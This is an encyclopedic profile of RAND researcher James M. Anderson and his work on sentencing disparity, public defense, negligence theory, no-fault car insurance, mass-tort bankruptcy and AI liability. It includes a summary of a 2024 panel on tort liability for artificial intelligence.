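# James M. Anderson of RAND: civil justice research and autonomous vehicle policy

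## From capital defense lawyer to director of RAND's Institute for Civil Justice

James M. Anderson is an American lawyer and researcher at RAND, a nonprofit research organization based in California, where he directs the Institute for Civil Justice (ICJ). The ICJ studies civil courts, liability, compensation and insurance. Anderson has published on sentencing, court-appointed lawyers, accident law and car insurance. He was also lead author of RAND's guide for policymakers on autonomous vehicles, which can do some or all of the driving themselves.

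Much of this work concerns torts, which are civil wrongs for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The most familiar kind is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who knows the brakes are failing, puts off the repair and hits a cyclist as a result owes the cyclist damages.

If software had been driving in that example, it would not be obvious whom the cyclist should sue. Anderson has spent a good part of his career on this question. In TalksOnLaw's *Driverless Cars*, an interview made for practicing lawyers, he argued that liability should in theory move from the driver to the vehicle's manufacturer or the software's developer. He also warned that the existing system of insurers and adjusters may slow or prevent that change. His warning draws on research into how injured people are compensated, which is the ICJ's subject.

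### Yale, a clerkship and death row

Anderson earned a bachelor's degree in ethics, politics and economics from Yale and then a law degree from Yale Law School. According to Stanford Law School's *James M. Anderson*, he next clerked for Judge Morton Greenberg of the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, then practiced for ten years as an assistant federal defender, a salaried lawyer for people who cannot afford one. His clients were prisoners sentenced to death, so most of his work must have been challenging convictions and sentences after trial.

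Neither that biography nor the American Law Institute's *James M. Anderson*, a member profile that places him in Pittsburgh, names the defender office or gives the years he worked there. Insurance Journal (2010) quoted Anderson in March 2010 about an ICJ study of no-fault car insurance he co-wrote, so if a clerkship and ten years of practice came before RAND, he earned his law degree in the 1990s or earlier.

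By March 2014 he was a senior behavioral scientist and taught at RAND's graduate school, according to *"Self Driving" Vehicles* (2014), RAND's notice for one of his talks. He still has the behavioral scientist title, although his degrees are in law and in social science close to the humanities. His research ranges from autonomous vehicles to the effect of zoning on crime. His years as a defender are most evident in his studies of how well different kinds of defense lawyers serve poor defendants. He is also an elected member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes restatements of the law, which American courts often follow.

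### RAND and the ICJ

RAND started in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit two years later. The Air Force remained its main client for two decades. According to RAND's *Obituary* (2008), RAND put Gustave Shubert, one of its vice presidents, in charge of new research on social and economic policy in 1968, and he founded the ICJ in 1979. Civil justice had little tradition of empirical research and little money to fund it. Some of the ICJ's early money came from philanthropy. The MacArthur Foundation's *RAND, Institute for Civil Justice* lists four grants between 1980 and 1987, totaling $4.2 million.

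When Shubert died, Deborah Hensler, a later director of the ICJ, told RAND that because of him, civil justice policy in the United States was "just a little bit better than it might have been", and people arguing about it now had to expect someone to ask where their data were.

The ICJ is now part of RAND's Justice Policy Program, which also covers policing, corrections, drug policy and court reform. Anderson has directed both the institute and the program. The earliest firm date for either post is October 2024, when RAND's *Panel Discussion*, an event invitation, listed him with both titles. He may well have held them for some time by then.

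It is also uncertain whom Anderson succeeded as ICJ director. Robert Reville became director on October 22, 2002, according to the Daily Journal's *RAND Institute for Civil Justice Elevates Executive to Director* (2002), and still held the post in December 2008. RAND's *Jamie Morikawa* lists an undated term as acting director for Morikawa, who is now associate director. Anderson was still ICJ director in July 2026, when RAND's *Contact Us* gave his name and telephone number. It is less clear whether he still runs the Justice Policy Program. TalksOnLaw's *James Anderson*, a short, undated biography, mentions only the ICJ post, but it may be incomplete.

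### Who pays, and who chooses the questions

RAND as a whole gets most of its money from the federal government. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* show about $556 million in revenue, gains and other support for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and federal agencies supplied 92 percent of its US contract and grant revenue. The ICJ has a different mix of funding. It pools grants from corporations, trade and professional associations, and individuals, and also receives government contracts and foundation money. RAND lists these sources on the ICJ's page but not how much each contributes.

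Requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine what RAND studies, though at the ICJ a Board of Advisors also influences the choice. The board advises the staff on new projects, consults with researchers about impartiality in reporting results, and helps raise support. The thirty members whom RAND listed in May 2026 included judges, lawyers who represent injured people, and the deputy general counsel of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation. They also included executives or lawyers from State Farm, Progressive, Travelers, Liberty Mutual and Johnson & Johnson. Several of these companies pay car-crash claims as part of their business, and Johnson & Johnson is a frequent defendant.

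Critics have objected to this arrangement for decades. Consumer Watchdog's *An Analysis and Critique of the RAND Corporation's Studies*, about the no-fault insurance research of the 1990s, cites RAND's acknowledgment in a 1991 report that the insurance industry provided more than half of the ICJ's funding. The group complained that insurers also supplied the data, including a sample of claims that 34 companies had closed over two weeks in 1987, and that only one of the law firms then on the board was identifiably a plaintiffs' firm. Inselbuch and Sackett (2015) made a similar charge about later work in *A Critique Of RAND's Three Reports On Asbestos Trusts And Asbestos Litigation*. They wrote that asbestos defendants and their insurers were the main funders of reports that accused plaintiffs of hiding evidence about which companies' asbestos had harmed them.

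These critics have interests of their own. Consumer Watchdog campaigned against no-fault laws, and a law firm that represents plaintiffs hosts the asbestos critique on its website. Anderson wrote none of the reports in question. The critics' interests do not change the facts about funding, and RAND itself disclosed the 1991 figure.

RAND uses several procedures to guard against bias. Its *Research Integrity* describes how RAND screens projects for conflicts of interest, requires disclosure by staff, reviews every research product, and publishes openly with the funders named. All ICJ reports go through peer review. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, which date from 1997 and were last revised in 2022, also require researchers to seek out and weigh competing perspectives. Pooled grants also help, because no single donor is buying a particular study.

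Rules like these affect how researchers carry out a study more than which studies they start. Consumer Watchdog's more durable complaint was that RAND had never studied questions such as how insurers treat people who file claims and whether they charge more in certain neighborhoods. Peer review of the finished reports would not have exposed that gap.

Anderson appears less exposed to corporate money than the institute. Stanford Law School lists mostly public funders for his projects, including the National Institute of Justice, the National Institutes of Health and the State of Pennsylvania. It also lists the ICJ, through which some corporate money reaches him.

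### Mass-tort bankruptcy after Purdue

Recent ICJ projects have covered eviction cases, wildfire insurance and the size of jury awards. One of the largest questions the institute has studied is what should happen when a single company has injured thousands of people and cannot or would rather not face them all in court. In 2026 Anderson and four colleagues published *Bankruptcy and Mass Torts After Harrington v. Purdue*. The lead author was Eric Helland, an economist at Claremont McKenna College who works part-time for RAND and, according to RAND's *Eric Helland*, studies mass litigation. The others were Morikawa, Bethany Saunders-Medina and Lloyd Dixon, who had co-written the asbestos reports that Inselbuch and Sackett attacked. Anderson is listed fourth, and nobody outside the team can say which parts are his.

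A mass tort involves many people bringing similar injury claims against the same defendant, for instance over a drug or a building material. The defendant company can file for reorganization under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which halts the lawsuits and brings all the claims, including future ones, before one court. Often the company's owners or affiliates also have money but do not want to go bankrupt themselves, so they offer to pay into the fund for victims in exchange for a release that ends their own liability. A nonconsensual release binds even the claimants who refused the deal.

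This was the arrangement in the bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. The company's owners, members of the Sackler family, would have contributed money and received protection from suits, though they had not filed for bankruptcy. On June 27, 2024, in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, the US Supreme Court held that the Bankruptcy Code does not authorize such releases without the claimants' consent.

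The dissenting justices thought the decision would hurt victims. They said bankruptcy exists to "prevent a race to the courthouse by individual creditors", in which the fastest take everything and the rest get nothing. Alexander (2024), writing on a blog by lawyers who defend drug and device companies, said this matched experience in practice. The opposing argument is that the Sacklers were asking for the main benefit of bankruptcy without going through it, and that people who wanted to sue them would have lost that right against their will.

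Other companies had hoped to use the same route. *Bankruptcy v. Multidistrict Litigation for Mass Torts*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes how 3M put a subsidiary into bankruptcy to escape a vast set of suits over military earplugs. The suits were in multidistrict litigation, the federal procedure that gathers similar cases before one judge, and 3M argued that it was "broken beyond repair". The attempt failed. Opioid manufacturers and the Boy Scouts have also filed for bankruptcy, and Johnson & Johnson, whose assistant general counsel sits on the ICJ's board, has looked to bankruptcy for the same purpose.

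Helland, Anderson and their colleagues asked how much of this global resolution, a single settlement of all present and future claims, is still possible. According to RAND's summary, reproduced by Byron Stier, a law professor who edits a blog on mass torts, Purdue did reach a settlement after the ruling, but it remains uncertain how far other parties can achieve or approximate a global resolution. This caution seems right, because the parties in Purdue had negotiated for years before the Court rejected their plan, and a company starting negotiations from scratch may find holdouts much harder to win over.

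Scholars outside RAND have proposed ways forward, including legislation. In 1994 Congress added an exception to the Bankruptcy Code, section 524(g), that lets courts in asbestos cases send claims to a trust and shield certain other parties. *The Supreme Court Sack[ler]s Third-Party Releases in Chapter 11* argues that Congress should now decide whether, and on what terms, to extend that exception beyond asbestos. Another proposal would leave the statute unchanged and interpret consent by borrowing from class actions, where people who receive proper notice and do not opt out are bound by the result. Its effect would depend largely on whether an injured person's silence counts as agreement. If it does, a claimant who never opened the notice would be in nearly the same position as before *Harrington*.

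### The 2024 panel on AI liability

On October 24, 2024, the ICJ and a sister unit at RAND, the Feinberg Center for Catastrophic Risk Management and Compensation, held a two-hour panel in Arlington, Virginia, on tort liability for artificial intelligence. The invitation listed Anderson as moderator. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025), the summary RAND published on September 29, 2025, instead lists Anita Chandra, who heads the RAND division that includes Anderson's program. Because the summary was written after the event, Chandra probably moderated. Its opinions are those of the panelists and other participants, with no consensus implied, and none can be attributed to Anderson.

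The four panelists were Ian Engdahl, who sues companies on behalf of consumers; Andrew Song, who was chief operating officer of a firm that sells AI for clinical research; David Snyder, who represented an insurers' trade association; and Miriam Vogel, who ran a nonprofit that works to reduce harm from AI.

Intellectual property disputes dominated AI litigation at the time, but participants expected more suits over data breaches, consumer protection and antitrust. Data breaches were their clearest example of how liability could shift. Today victims usually sue the company that lost their data. If the attacker used an AI system to write the fraudulent emails or automate the hacking, plaintiffs might sue the system's developer instead. Reasonable care would then require the developer to foresee misuse, design against it, and monitor how people use the model after release.

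They also discussed *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit alleging that a chatbot failed to intervene or give a warning when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. (Saunders-Medina dates it to 2023, but the docket number is from 2024.) The complaint included claims of negligence, strict product liability (under which a seller can owe damages for a defective product even if it was not careless), and violation of a state law against deceptive trade practices.

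Participants disagreed about whether courts or regulators should take the lead. Courts can decide case by case and start from existing principles, such as the duty of care. But judges often lack technical knowledge, rulings may differ from state to state, and a lawsuit comes only after someone has been hurt. Regulators can act earlier and set clear rules, though participants doubted that Congress would move quickly and worried that detailed rules would lock in outdated assumptions.

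Panelists said insurers could reward safer practice through pricing, and praised a 2023 model bulletin on insurers' own use of AI, which 24 states had adopted by May 2025. This favorable view of insurers should be discounted somewhat, because an insurance trade association was represented on the panel and contributions from the advisory boards of the ICJ and the Feinberg Center paid for the summary. Saunders-Medina discloses the funding and lists Snyder's affiliation.

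The discussion produced six proposals: baseline safety standards, rules tailored to each industry, courts for the cases that regulation misses, supervised test environments, legal protection for firms that meet recognized standards, and liability shared among developers, deployers and users. Because the list includes both courts and regulation, it leaves the debate between them largely unresolved. The last proposal is closest to Anderson's own research, and it is also the least finished, because it has no rule for dividing liability among the three groups.

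## Studies of defense lawyers, judges and sentences

Anderson published on criminal courts before he published on liability, and he has studied several times how much a defendant's sentence depends on who handles the case. Simple comparisons of lawyers' or judges' results cannot show this, because a lawyer who wins often may be skilled or may pick strong cases, and a judge who gives long sentences may have happened to hear many violent cases.

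Some courts avoid this problem by accident because they assign cases by lot or in strict rotation, which gives every judge or lawyer roughly the same mix. With enough cases, a persistent gap in results must then come from the people handling them. Researchers call this a natural experiment because an ordinary court rule assigns cases much as a scientist would in a randomized trial.

### Federal judges before and after the Guidelines

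Anderson was still a defender when he published his study of federal judges. His co-authors were Jeffrey Kling, an economist then at Princeton, and Kate Stith, a Yale law professor who had recently co-written a book on the federal Sentencing Guidelines.

Before the Guidelines, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence within wide statutory limits, and higher courts rarely interfered. In an experiment published in 1974, researchers sent identical case files to 50 judges. For one defendant, the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose three years. Congress passed a reform act in 1984, and the Guidelines took effect in November 1987. They put each case in one of 258 boxes on a grid, according to the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. The longest sentence allowed in a box was 25 percent above the shortest.

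In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), Anderson, Kling and Stith examined whether the federal sentencing guidelines had reduced differences between judges' sentences. They defined disparity as the variation in sentences that comes from which judge handles the case. This definition excludes, for example, harsher penalties for crack than for powder cocaine, even if those penalties are unfair.

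Court clerks in many districts assigned cases by lot, in some places by drawing judges' names from cards shuffled in the dark. The researchers interviewed clerks and tested whether judges in the same office received similar shares of drug, violent and fraud cases. They dropped offices that failed this test, which left 77,201 cases from 1981 to 1993 in 26 offices.

Their basic measure for an office with two judges is

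D = (harsher judge's average sentence − more lenient judge's average) ÷ office average.

Dividing by the office average keeps D unchanged if every sentence doubles. Even two identical judges would show some gap, because each hears a limited number of cases. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that separates true differences from chance and allows for the many cases that end without prison. The correction lowered the estimated gap for 1986–87 from about 31 percent to 17 percent.

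That 17 percent equaled 4.9 months. In 1988–93 the expected gap between two judges in the same office was 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The gap shrank less in months than in percentage terms because the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35. When Anderson and colleagues followed the same judges across the change, they found that the gap fell from 17 or 18 percent to between 8 and 13 percent. Their most cautious comparison, which leaves out 1988 as a transition year, shows a smaller fall that could be due to chance.

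It is less certain that the Guidelines caused the decline. They applied only to crimes committed after they took effect, and about half the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 fell outside them. The researchers suspected that a substantial part of the decline came from the mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes that Congress enacted in 1986.

They also measured the sentence a judge announced, which before 1987 often differed from the time a prisoner served. Parole officials set the time served, using their own grid, and may already have evened out many differences between judges. The reform act abolished parole and gave more influence to prosecutors, whose practices varied widely. A judge could reduce a defendant's sentence for helping prosecutors only if the prosecutor asked. In 1994, judges granted such reductions in 8.5 percent of cases in Connecticut and 49.3 percent in eastern Pennsylvania.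 The Guidelines may therefore have moved some of the disparity to an earlier and less visible stage.

Other researchers got mixed results. Joel Waldfogel studied three districts and found that the gap between judges had grown in two of them. Anderson and colleagues replied that most of the districts in rival studies did not appear to assign cases randomly throughout. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback made a similar comparison in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity* (1999). In an early version, the share of sentence variation they could trace to the judge fell by about half, from only about 2 percent. Anderson and colleagues argued that judges' average sentences can differ greatly even when the judge accounts for a small share of the total variation.

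The Supreme Court later made the Guidelines advisory, which let researchers study the reverse change. Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, used records of almost 400,000 defendants and found that differences between judges had doubled. This is good evidence that binding rules had been limiting those differences.

### Philadelphia's one-in-five rule

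Anderson next applied the method to defense lawyers, with Paul Heaton, an economist then at RAND who also worked with him on no-fault insurance. The Defender Association of Philadelphia, a nonprofit public defender, had long represented nearly all poor defendants in the city except those charged with murder, for whom judges appointed private lawyers. In April 1993, a clerk with a log book began assigning every fifth murder defendant to the association, which left almost no opportunity for anyone to influence which cases it received.

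Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, followed 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. Many changed lawyers after the first assignment. Some hired their own, and the public defender's office had to give up cases that posed a conflict of interest, such as those in which it had once represented a witness. By the formal arraignment, an early court hearing, only 59.2 percent of the 480 defendants first assigned to a public defender still had one, and 15.5 percent of the other 2,677 had gained one.

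Sorting defendants by their eventual lawyer would have brought back the original bias, since people who switched may have had unusual cases. The researchers instead compared the groups as first assigned and then scaled up the difference, a method known as instrumental variables. The arithmetic for life sentences is short:

- 26.2 percent of defendants first assigned to appointed lawyers received life, compared with 19.5 percent of those first assigned to public defenders. The gap is 6.7 percentage points.
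- The share who actually had a public defender differed between the groups by 43.7 points.
- The estimated effect of having a public defender is therefore 6.7 ÷ 0.437, or about 15 points.

Adjusting for the defendants' charges, records and other characteristics raises the estimate to 16 points, a reduction of 62 percent. By the same method, public defenders cut expected time in prison by 2.6 years, or 24 percent, and the chance of a murder conviction by 11 points, or 19 percent. About 80 percent of clients were found guilty of at least one charge, and public defenders made no detectable difference to that rate.

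The murder-conviction figure is the weakest of these. Without the adjustments, it is only 5 points, which could be due to chance, and even the adjusted figure is not statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The evidence for the life-sentence result is much stronger, and the result also appears when the comparison is limited to co-defendants in the same case. Death sentences were too rare to support any conclusion.

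Anderson and Heaton also analyzed the same data as many earlier studies had, by comparing defendants according to the lawyer they had at arraignment. With this method, the effect on murder convictions disappeared, and the effect on life sentences fell to 5 percentage points. Those earlier studies had found little difference between types of lawyer, so they may have missed a real one.

Plea bargaining seems to be part of the explanation. Public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, probably to lesser charges that did not carry a life sentence. To find out why, the researchers interviewed 20 judges and lawyers, who mostly cited money and independence. An appointed lawyer received a flat $1,333 to prepare a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each day in court. Lawyers therefore earned nothing for an extra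 day of preparation. The researchers calculated that appointed lawyers would make just over $2 an hour if they worked the hours typical of federal death penalty trials.

Appointed lawyers also depended on judges for their next case and for permission to hire experts, and most worked alone. Public defenders were salaried, put two lawyers on every murder case, and had their own investigators and social workers. They could spend hours winning the trust of a young client who ought to take a plea. One appointed lawyer told the researchers that "time with the client was highly overrated", and others thought the public defenders pushed too hard for pleas. The interviews make the explanation plausible, but they cannot show how much of the gap comes from fees, teamwork or judges' choice of lawyers.

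Anderson disclosed in the article that he had worked for the Defender Association, one of the two sides being compared, from 1996 to 2004, in its unit for prisoners challenging death sentences. This should have little effect on the main numbers, since a clerk assigned the cases and the outcomes came from court records. There is more reason for caution about the interviews, although 13 of the 20 people interviewed were lawyers who took appointments.

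Radha Iyengar compared public defenders with appointed lawyers in federal courts, where appointed lawyers are paid by the hour, and found that public defenders reduced sentences by 16 percent. The comparable figure for Philadelphia was 31 percent, which suggests that Philadelphia was an extreme case.

RAND published a working version of the study in December 2011. Two months later, Philadelphia's court raised the fee for lead lawyers in death penalty cases to a flat $10,000. Lawyers had been suing over the old fees since June 2011, and a judge had just called those fees "grossly inadequate", so the study was at most one influence among several. The new schedule left fees for other murder cases unchanged and kept the flat rate, so lawyers still earned nothing extra for preparing longer.

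### Holistic defense in the Bronx

The Philadelphia results suggested that a team does better than a lawyer working alone. Holistic defense extends this idea by having criminal lawyers work in teams with social workers and with civil, family and immigration lawyers. A traditional office concentrates on the criminal case, while a holistic office treats the charge as one of several connected problems and may also help a client get drug treatment, keep an apartment or avoid deportation.

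Supporters of the approach expected lighter sentences and less reoffending. Critics such as the law scholar Brooks Holland feared that the extra services would take attention and money from trial work. Many offices had adopted some version of it anyway, and Montana had written a pilot program into law.

*The Effects of Holistic Defense on Criminal Justice Outcomes* (2019), by Anderson, Maya Buenaventura and Heaton, was the first large test of holistic defense. Buenaventura was an assistant policy analyst at RAND, and Heaton had moved to the University of Pennsylvania Law School. The paper compared the Bronx Defenders, a holistic office founded in 1997, with the much older and more traditional Legal Aid Society. The two offices take turns covering the shifts when defendants first appear in court, so which office represents a defendant depends largely on the day of that appearance.

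People arrested on a weekend may differ from those arrested midweek. Because the shift schedule changed repeatedly, the researchers could compare defendants who appeared on the same day of the week under different schedules. They used 587,487 cases from 2000–2007 and 2012–2014, leaving out the years between because state records undercounted the Bronx Defenders' cases. The shifts did not assign defendants strictly at random, and the researchers found slight differences between the groups, such as in the share facing drug charges. However, the convictions and sentences they predicted from defendants' charges and criminal records were nearly the same for both groups.

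| Outcome | Legal Aid average | Estimated effect of holistic defense |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 74.4% | No significant change |
| Sentenced to jail | 25.4% | Down 3.9 points (16%) |
| Sentence length, counting no jail as zero | 40.2 days | Down 9.5 days (24%) |
| Arrested again before the case ended | 14.8% | Up 1.9 points (13%) |

Anderson and colleagues attributed the extra arrests largely to more of the Bronx Defenders' clients being free while their cases were pending, and to those cases lasting about 9 percent longer. They found no measurable effect of holistic defense on further contact with the criminal justice system from one year after the first court appearance onward. They estimated that holistic defense had saved nearly 1.1 million days of custody over ten years, and $165 million on housing prisoners.

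Neither camp predicted this result. Trial work did not suffer, but the services did not reduce reoffending either. The researchers tentatively attribute the result to holistic defense giving courts better information. Busy prosecutors and judges cannot easily tell which defendants are safe to release, and they discount what defense lawyers tell them because every lawyer asks for leniency. A social worker's account of a client's treatment or family may be more convincing.

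The study cannot rule out that the Bronx Defenders hired different kinds of lawyers. Two of the three judges interviewed saw no real difference in quality between the offices, though a change of four points in the jail rate would be hard for a judge to notice. Legal Aid became more holistic during the study. Its Bronx trial office had one social worker for every 12.4 lawyers in 2009 and one for every 8.5 by 2013, so the estimates may understate the benefit of holistic defense over a strictly traditional office.

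The data did not cover housing, jobs, family life or immigration status, which are much of what holistic defense is meant to protect. It is also unclear how well the results would apply elsewhere. An earlier study of a court circuit in the Southeast linked holistic defense to more convictions and incarceration, but it compared cases before and after the program began and had no natural experiment to separate the program's effects from those of other changes.

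An Oregon legislative committee had a copy of the article among its documents for the 2019 session.

### Anderson on public defense

Anderson's published statements on public defense, most of them made jointly, favor institutions over individual talent. In 2012 he and Heaton suggested that courts learn from medicine, which has tried to make results depend less on the skill of one professional. They also argued that courts, in applying the constitutional right to effective counsel, tolerate an "enormous and troubling chasm" between types of lawyer. In 2019 he, Buenaventura and Heaton contrasted team defense with the "heroic solitary lawyer".

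They also addressed the political worry that better defense would mean more acquittals of guilty people. In the Bronx, the conviction rate did not change, and defendants benefited from lighter punishment. In a post for the American Law Institute's *ALI Adviser*, Anderson and Buenaventura wrote that defense for the poor deserves "a more prominent place in conversations about how to address mass incarceration". They called for research in other jurisdictions and on effects beyond the criminal courts.

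## Tort theory and the no-fault insurance study

Anderson wrote about accident law before he published the Philadelphia and Bronx studies. His 2007 article in the *Utah Law Review* examines how courts decide whether someone was careless. The article is theoretical and has no original data, but he ended it by calling for evidence about particular kinds of accident. In 2010 he, Paul Heaton and Stephen Carroll published evidence of that kind in a study of no-fault car insurance. RAND's guide to autonomous vehicles draws on both works.

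### The negligence formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case, a tugboat operator had carelessly rearranged the lines holding a group of barges on the Hudson River. One barge, loaded with flour, drifted off, struck another ship's propeller, sprang a leak and sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept a watchman aboard. He put the question as algebra. A party is negligent for skipping a precaution if

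B < P × L,

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution would only make the harm less likely, P is the reduction in probability.

According to *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, Hand mentioned this test in only eleven opinions and never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent. Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a judge, revived it, and it became central to the economic theory of accidents.

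Anderson (2007), in *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection*, argued that the Hand formula gives no definite answer until a court decides which precautions to count. Hand considered the missing watchman, but he could also have asked whether the barge's designers could have made it less likely to leak, or whether the other ship could have avoided the collision.

These invented figures illustrate the problem. Suppose a courier drives over a mountain pass, and each trip carries a 10 in 100,000 chance of a crash that costs other people $500,000. The expected harm is $50 a trip. Driving more slowly would lower the chance to 6 in 100,000 and the expected harm to $30. Taking a longer valley road would lower the chance to 1 in 100,000 and the expected harm to $5.

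| Precaution the court counts | Burden (B) | Expected harm prevented (P × L) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving more slowly | $30 | $20 | Not negligent |
| Taking the valley road | $35 | $45 | Negligent |

A court that considers only how the courier drove would find no negligence, but one that also considers the route would find the courier negligent. If the valley road runs through a village and the detour adds $15 of expected harm there, the second court would also find no negligence, because the net benefit falls to $30, which is less than the $35 cost.

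Perry (2024), writing in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, found very few signs that courts are willing to consider the harm a precaution does to bystanders. For example, a newspaper that withholds unconfirmed details about an alleged swindler protects someone who may be innocent but leaves other people open to fraud.

### Why courts cannot simply count everything

Anderson used an old example to show why a longer list of precautions would not solve the problem. A railroad's engines throw sparks onto a farmer's crops. Suppose the best long-term solution is for the railroad to buy engines that do not spark, but it has not. If the farmer knows that courts will hold the railroad liable for its engines, she has no financial reason to leave a gap between her crops and the track. If courts instead consider only what the farmer should have done given the existing engines, she will leave the gap, but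 the railroad will have no reason to buy better engines.

The same conflict appears in disputes over causation. In one case Anderson discussed, a company left explosive blasting caps on a site. A boy took them home, showed them to his mother and later traded them to another boy, who was injured. The court had to decide whether the mother's carelessness ended the company's liability. Ending it would give companies less reason to secure explosives, but keeping it would give parents less reason to take them away from children.

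Anderson proposed arranging precautions on a scale from the short run to the long run. At the short end, nearly everything is fixed, and the question is whether the driver was watching the road. Choosing a different route or buying new tires comes further along, then buying a different car, then giving up driving. Ordinary negligence cases fall near the short end, and defective design cases much further along, because courts ask whether the manufacturer could have built the product differently. For example, the Colorado Supreme Court revived a suit by an injured motorcyclist who argued that Honda could have added crash bars cheaply.

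The choice of variables also affects a rival test proposed by Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of accident law, and Jon Hirschoff. Their test places liability on the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent a harm at the lowest cost. When a dangerous car hits a pedestrian, that party may be the pedestrian if the court takes the car as given, the driver if the court considers the choice of car, or the manufacturer if the court considers the car's design. Anderson thanked Calabresi and said the article would not have been possible without him.

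Posner and Calabresi had disagreed in the same way about lawnmowers. Posner objected that if manufacturers had to pay whenever a blade struck a stone, people mowing lawns would have less reason to pick up stones. Calabresi cared more about who could make mowing safer over time. Anderson thought neither could win the argument without knowing what a safer mower costs and how much people's behavior would change.

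He saw one advantage in regulation here. If a government bans a dangerous car, pedestrians have as much reason to be careful as before, because the ban does not change who pays after a crash. But a mistaken ban can end a useful activity, so he suggested limiting regulation to precautions whose value is fairly certain.

### A reply from law and economics

Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci, an economist then at Utrecht University, had already offered a way to choose the variables. His *On the Definitions of Care and Activity Level* argues that a court should count a precaution only if the gain in safety from enforcing it exceeds the cost of checking whether people took it. He was responding to the usual distinction between care, which is how cautiously people do something, and activity level, which is how often they do it. A man who cycles home along a highway instead of on a safer path could be described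 as taking too little care or as doing too much highway cycling. Dari-Mattiacci concluded that "care" is whatever courts choose to examine.

This reply is strong because it supplies the selection rule that Anderson said was missing and explains why courts rarely ask whether a driver should have made fewer trips, a question that would be expensive to judge after a crash. Anderson had read a 2004 draft and objected that it was extremely abstract and ignored strategic behavior. The first objection is weak, since an abstract rule can still be correct. The second is better, because the railroad may skip the new engines in order to push the cost of fire prevention onto the farmer.

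Even a model that allowed for such behavior would need data on how much safety each precaution adds. Dari-Mattiacci's reply therefore refutes the claim that economics has no theory of which variables to count, but not Anderson's main conclusion that the right liability rule depends on facts about each kind of accident. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two Harvard scholars of law and economics, had defended the field against similar complaints by arguing that theories with easy answers have merely left out the complications, which Anderson could accept while still asking for the data.

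Anderson ended by returning to the barge case, in which Hand made the tugboat and the harbormaster's employer pay for the collision but not for the sinking, which a watchman could have prevented. Hand may have been right if tug crews were already as careful as they could be and watchmen were cheap, though his ruling seems to reward careless tug crews. Anderson listed car insurance among the subjects on which the evidence conflicted. Two studies had found that no-fault laws increased accidents, and a third had found that they did not.

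### How no-fault insurance works

Under the tort system, a person hurt in a crash must show that another driver was at fault to collect from that driver or the driver's insurer. The payment can cover medical bills, lost wages, and noneconomic damages such as pain and suffering. Under no-fault, the victim's own insurer pays medical bills and other economic losses through coverage called personal injury protection, regardless of who caused the crash. In return, victims may not sue for pain and suffering unless their injuries pass a threshold.

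A monetary threshold lets victims sue once their medical bills exceed a set amount. A verbal threshold lets them sue only for injuries listed in the statute, most of them serious. RAND's *How Big Is the Price Tag for Excess Auto Injury Claims?* counted eleven states with monetary thresholds in 1988 and three with verbal ones (Florida, Michigan and New York).

Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, found little evidence that victims were running up bills to pass monetary thresholds. They estimated that modest thresholds, some as low as a few hundred dollars, cut the number of successful tort claimants by half, and that the strictest might exclude nine-tenths of potential claimants.

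The idea of no-fault car insurance came from workers' compensation, which pays injured employees without asking who was at fault. Between 1915 and 1940, academics recommended extending that approach to car accidents. Massachusetts started the first U.S. no-fault system in 1971, according to the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that favors free markets, and several other states followed during the decade. Supporters expected faster and fairer payment, less fraud and fewer lawsuits. They also expected premiums to fall, because insurers would spend less on litigation.

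### The 2010 study

In *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, Anderson, Heaton and Carroll asked why no-fault laws had lost support. With about 25 years of data, they could compare no-fault states with tort states over time.

No-fault insurance did not reduce premiums as promised. In 1987, injury costs under no-fault were 12 percent higher than under tort, and by 2004 they were 73 percent higher. In RAND's announcement of the study, which Insurance Journal quoted, Anderson called no-fault "a classic example of the law of unintended consequences".

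Anderson and colleagues traced most of the gap to medical costs. Accident victims in no-fault states used more medical services, especially specialist care, and insurers there paid more for the same treatment. The Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *The Impact of Michigan's No-Fault Auto Insurance on Health Care Costs* suggests that prices are higher partly because car insurers are usually the first to pay for crash injuries in no-fault states and tend to pay more than health insurers do for the same service.

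RAND also reported that no-fault and tort states had grown more alike in lawsuits, excess claiming and payments for pain and suffering. This helps explain why no-fault did not pay for itself. It was supposed to cover more people and fund this by avoiding lawsuits, but as the difference in litigation shrank, so did the savings available to offset its larger medical bills.

A comparison of states cannot prove that no-fault caused the higher costs, because states with no-fault laws may have had expensive medical care for other reasons. A permanent difference could not explain why the gap grew from 12 to 73 percent, but medical prices might have risen faster in those states for reasons unrelated to car insurance.

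Timing also complicates the cost explanation. Engstrom (2012), in *An Alternative Explanation for No-Fault's Demise*, used congressional testimony and thousands of press and journal accounts to reexamine why no-fault faded, and described its fall from "inevitable" to "demise" as taking a single decade. If that decade began with the first laws in the early 1970s, most of the cost growth that Anderson and colleagues measured came too late to explain the initial loss of enthusiasm. The cost growth better explains why no-fault did not recover. In *Exit, Adversarialism, and the Stubborn Persistence of Tort* (2015), Engstrom describes how claims move out of no-fault programs into the courts while the programs themselves become slower, more combative and more dependent on lawyers, which is consistent with the convergence RAND found.

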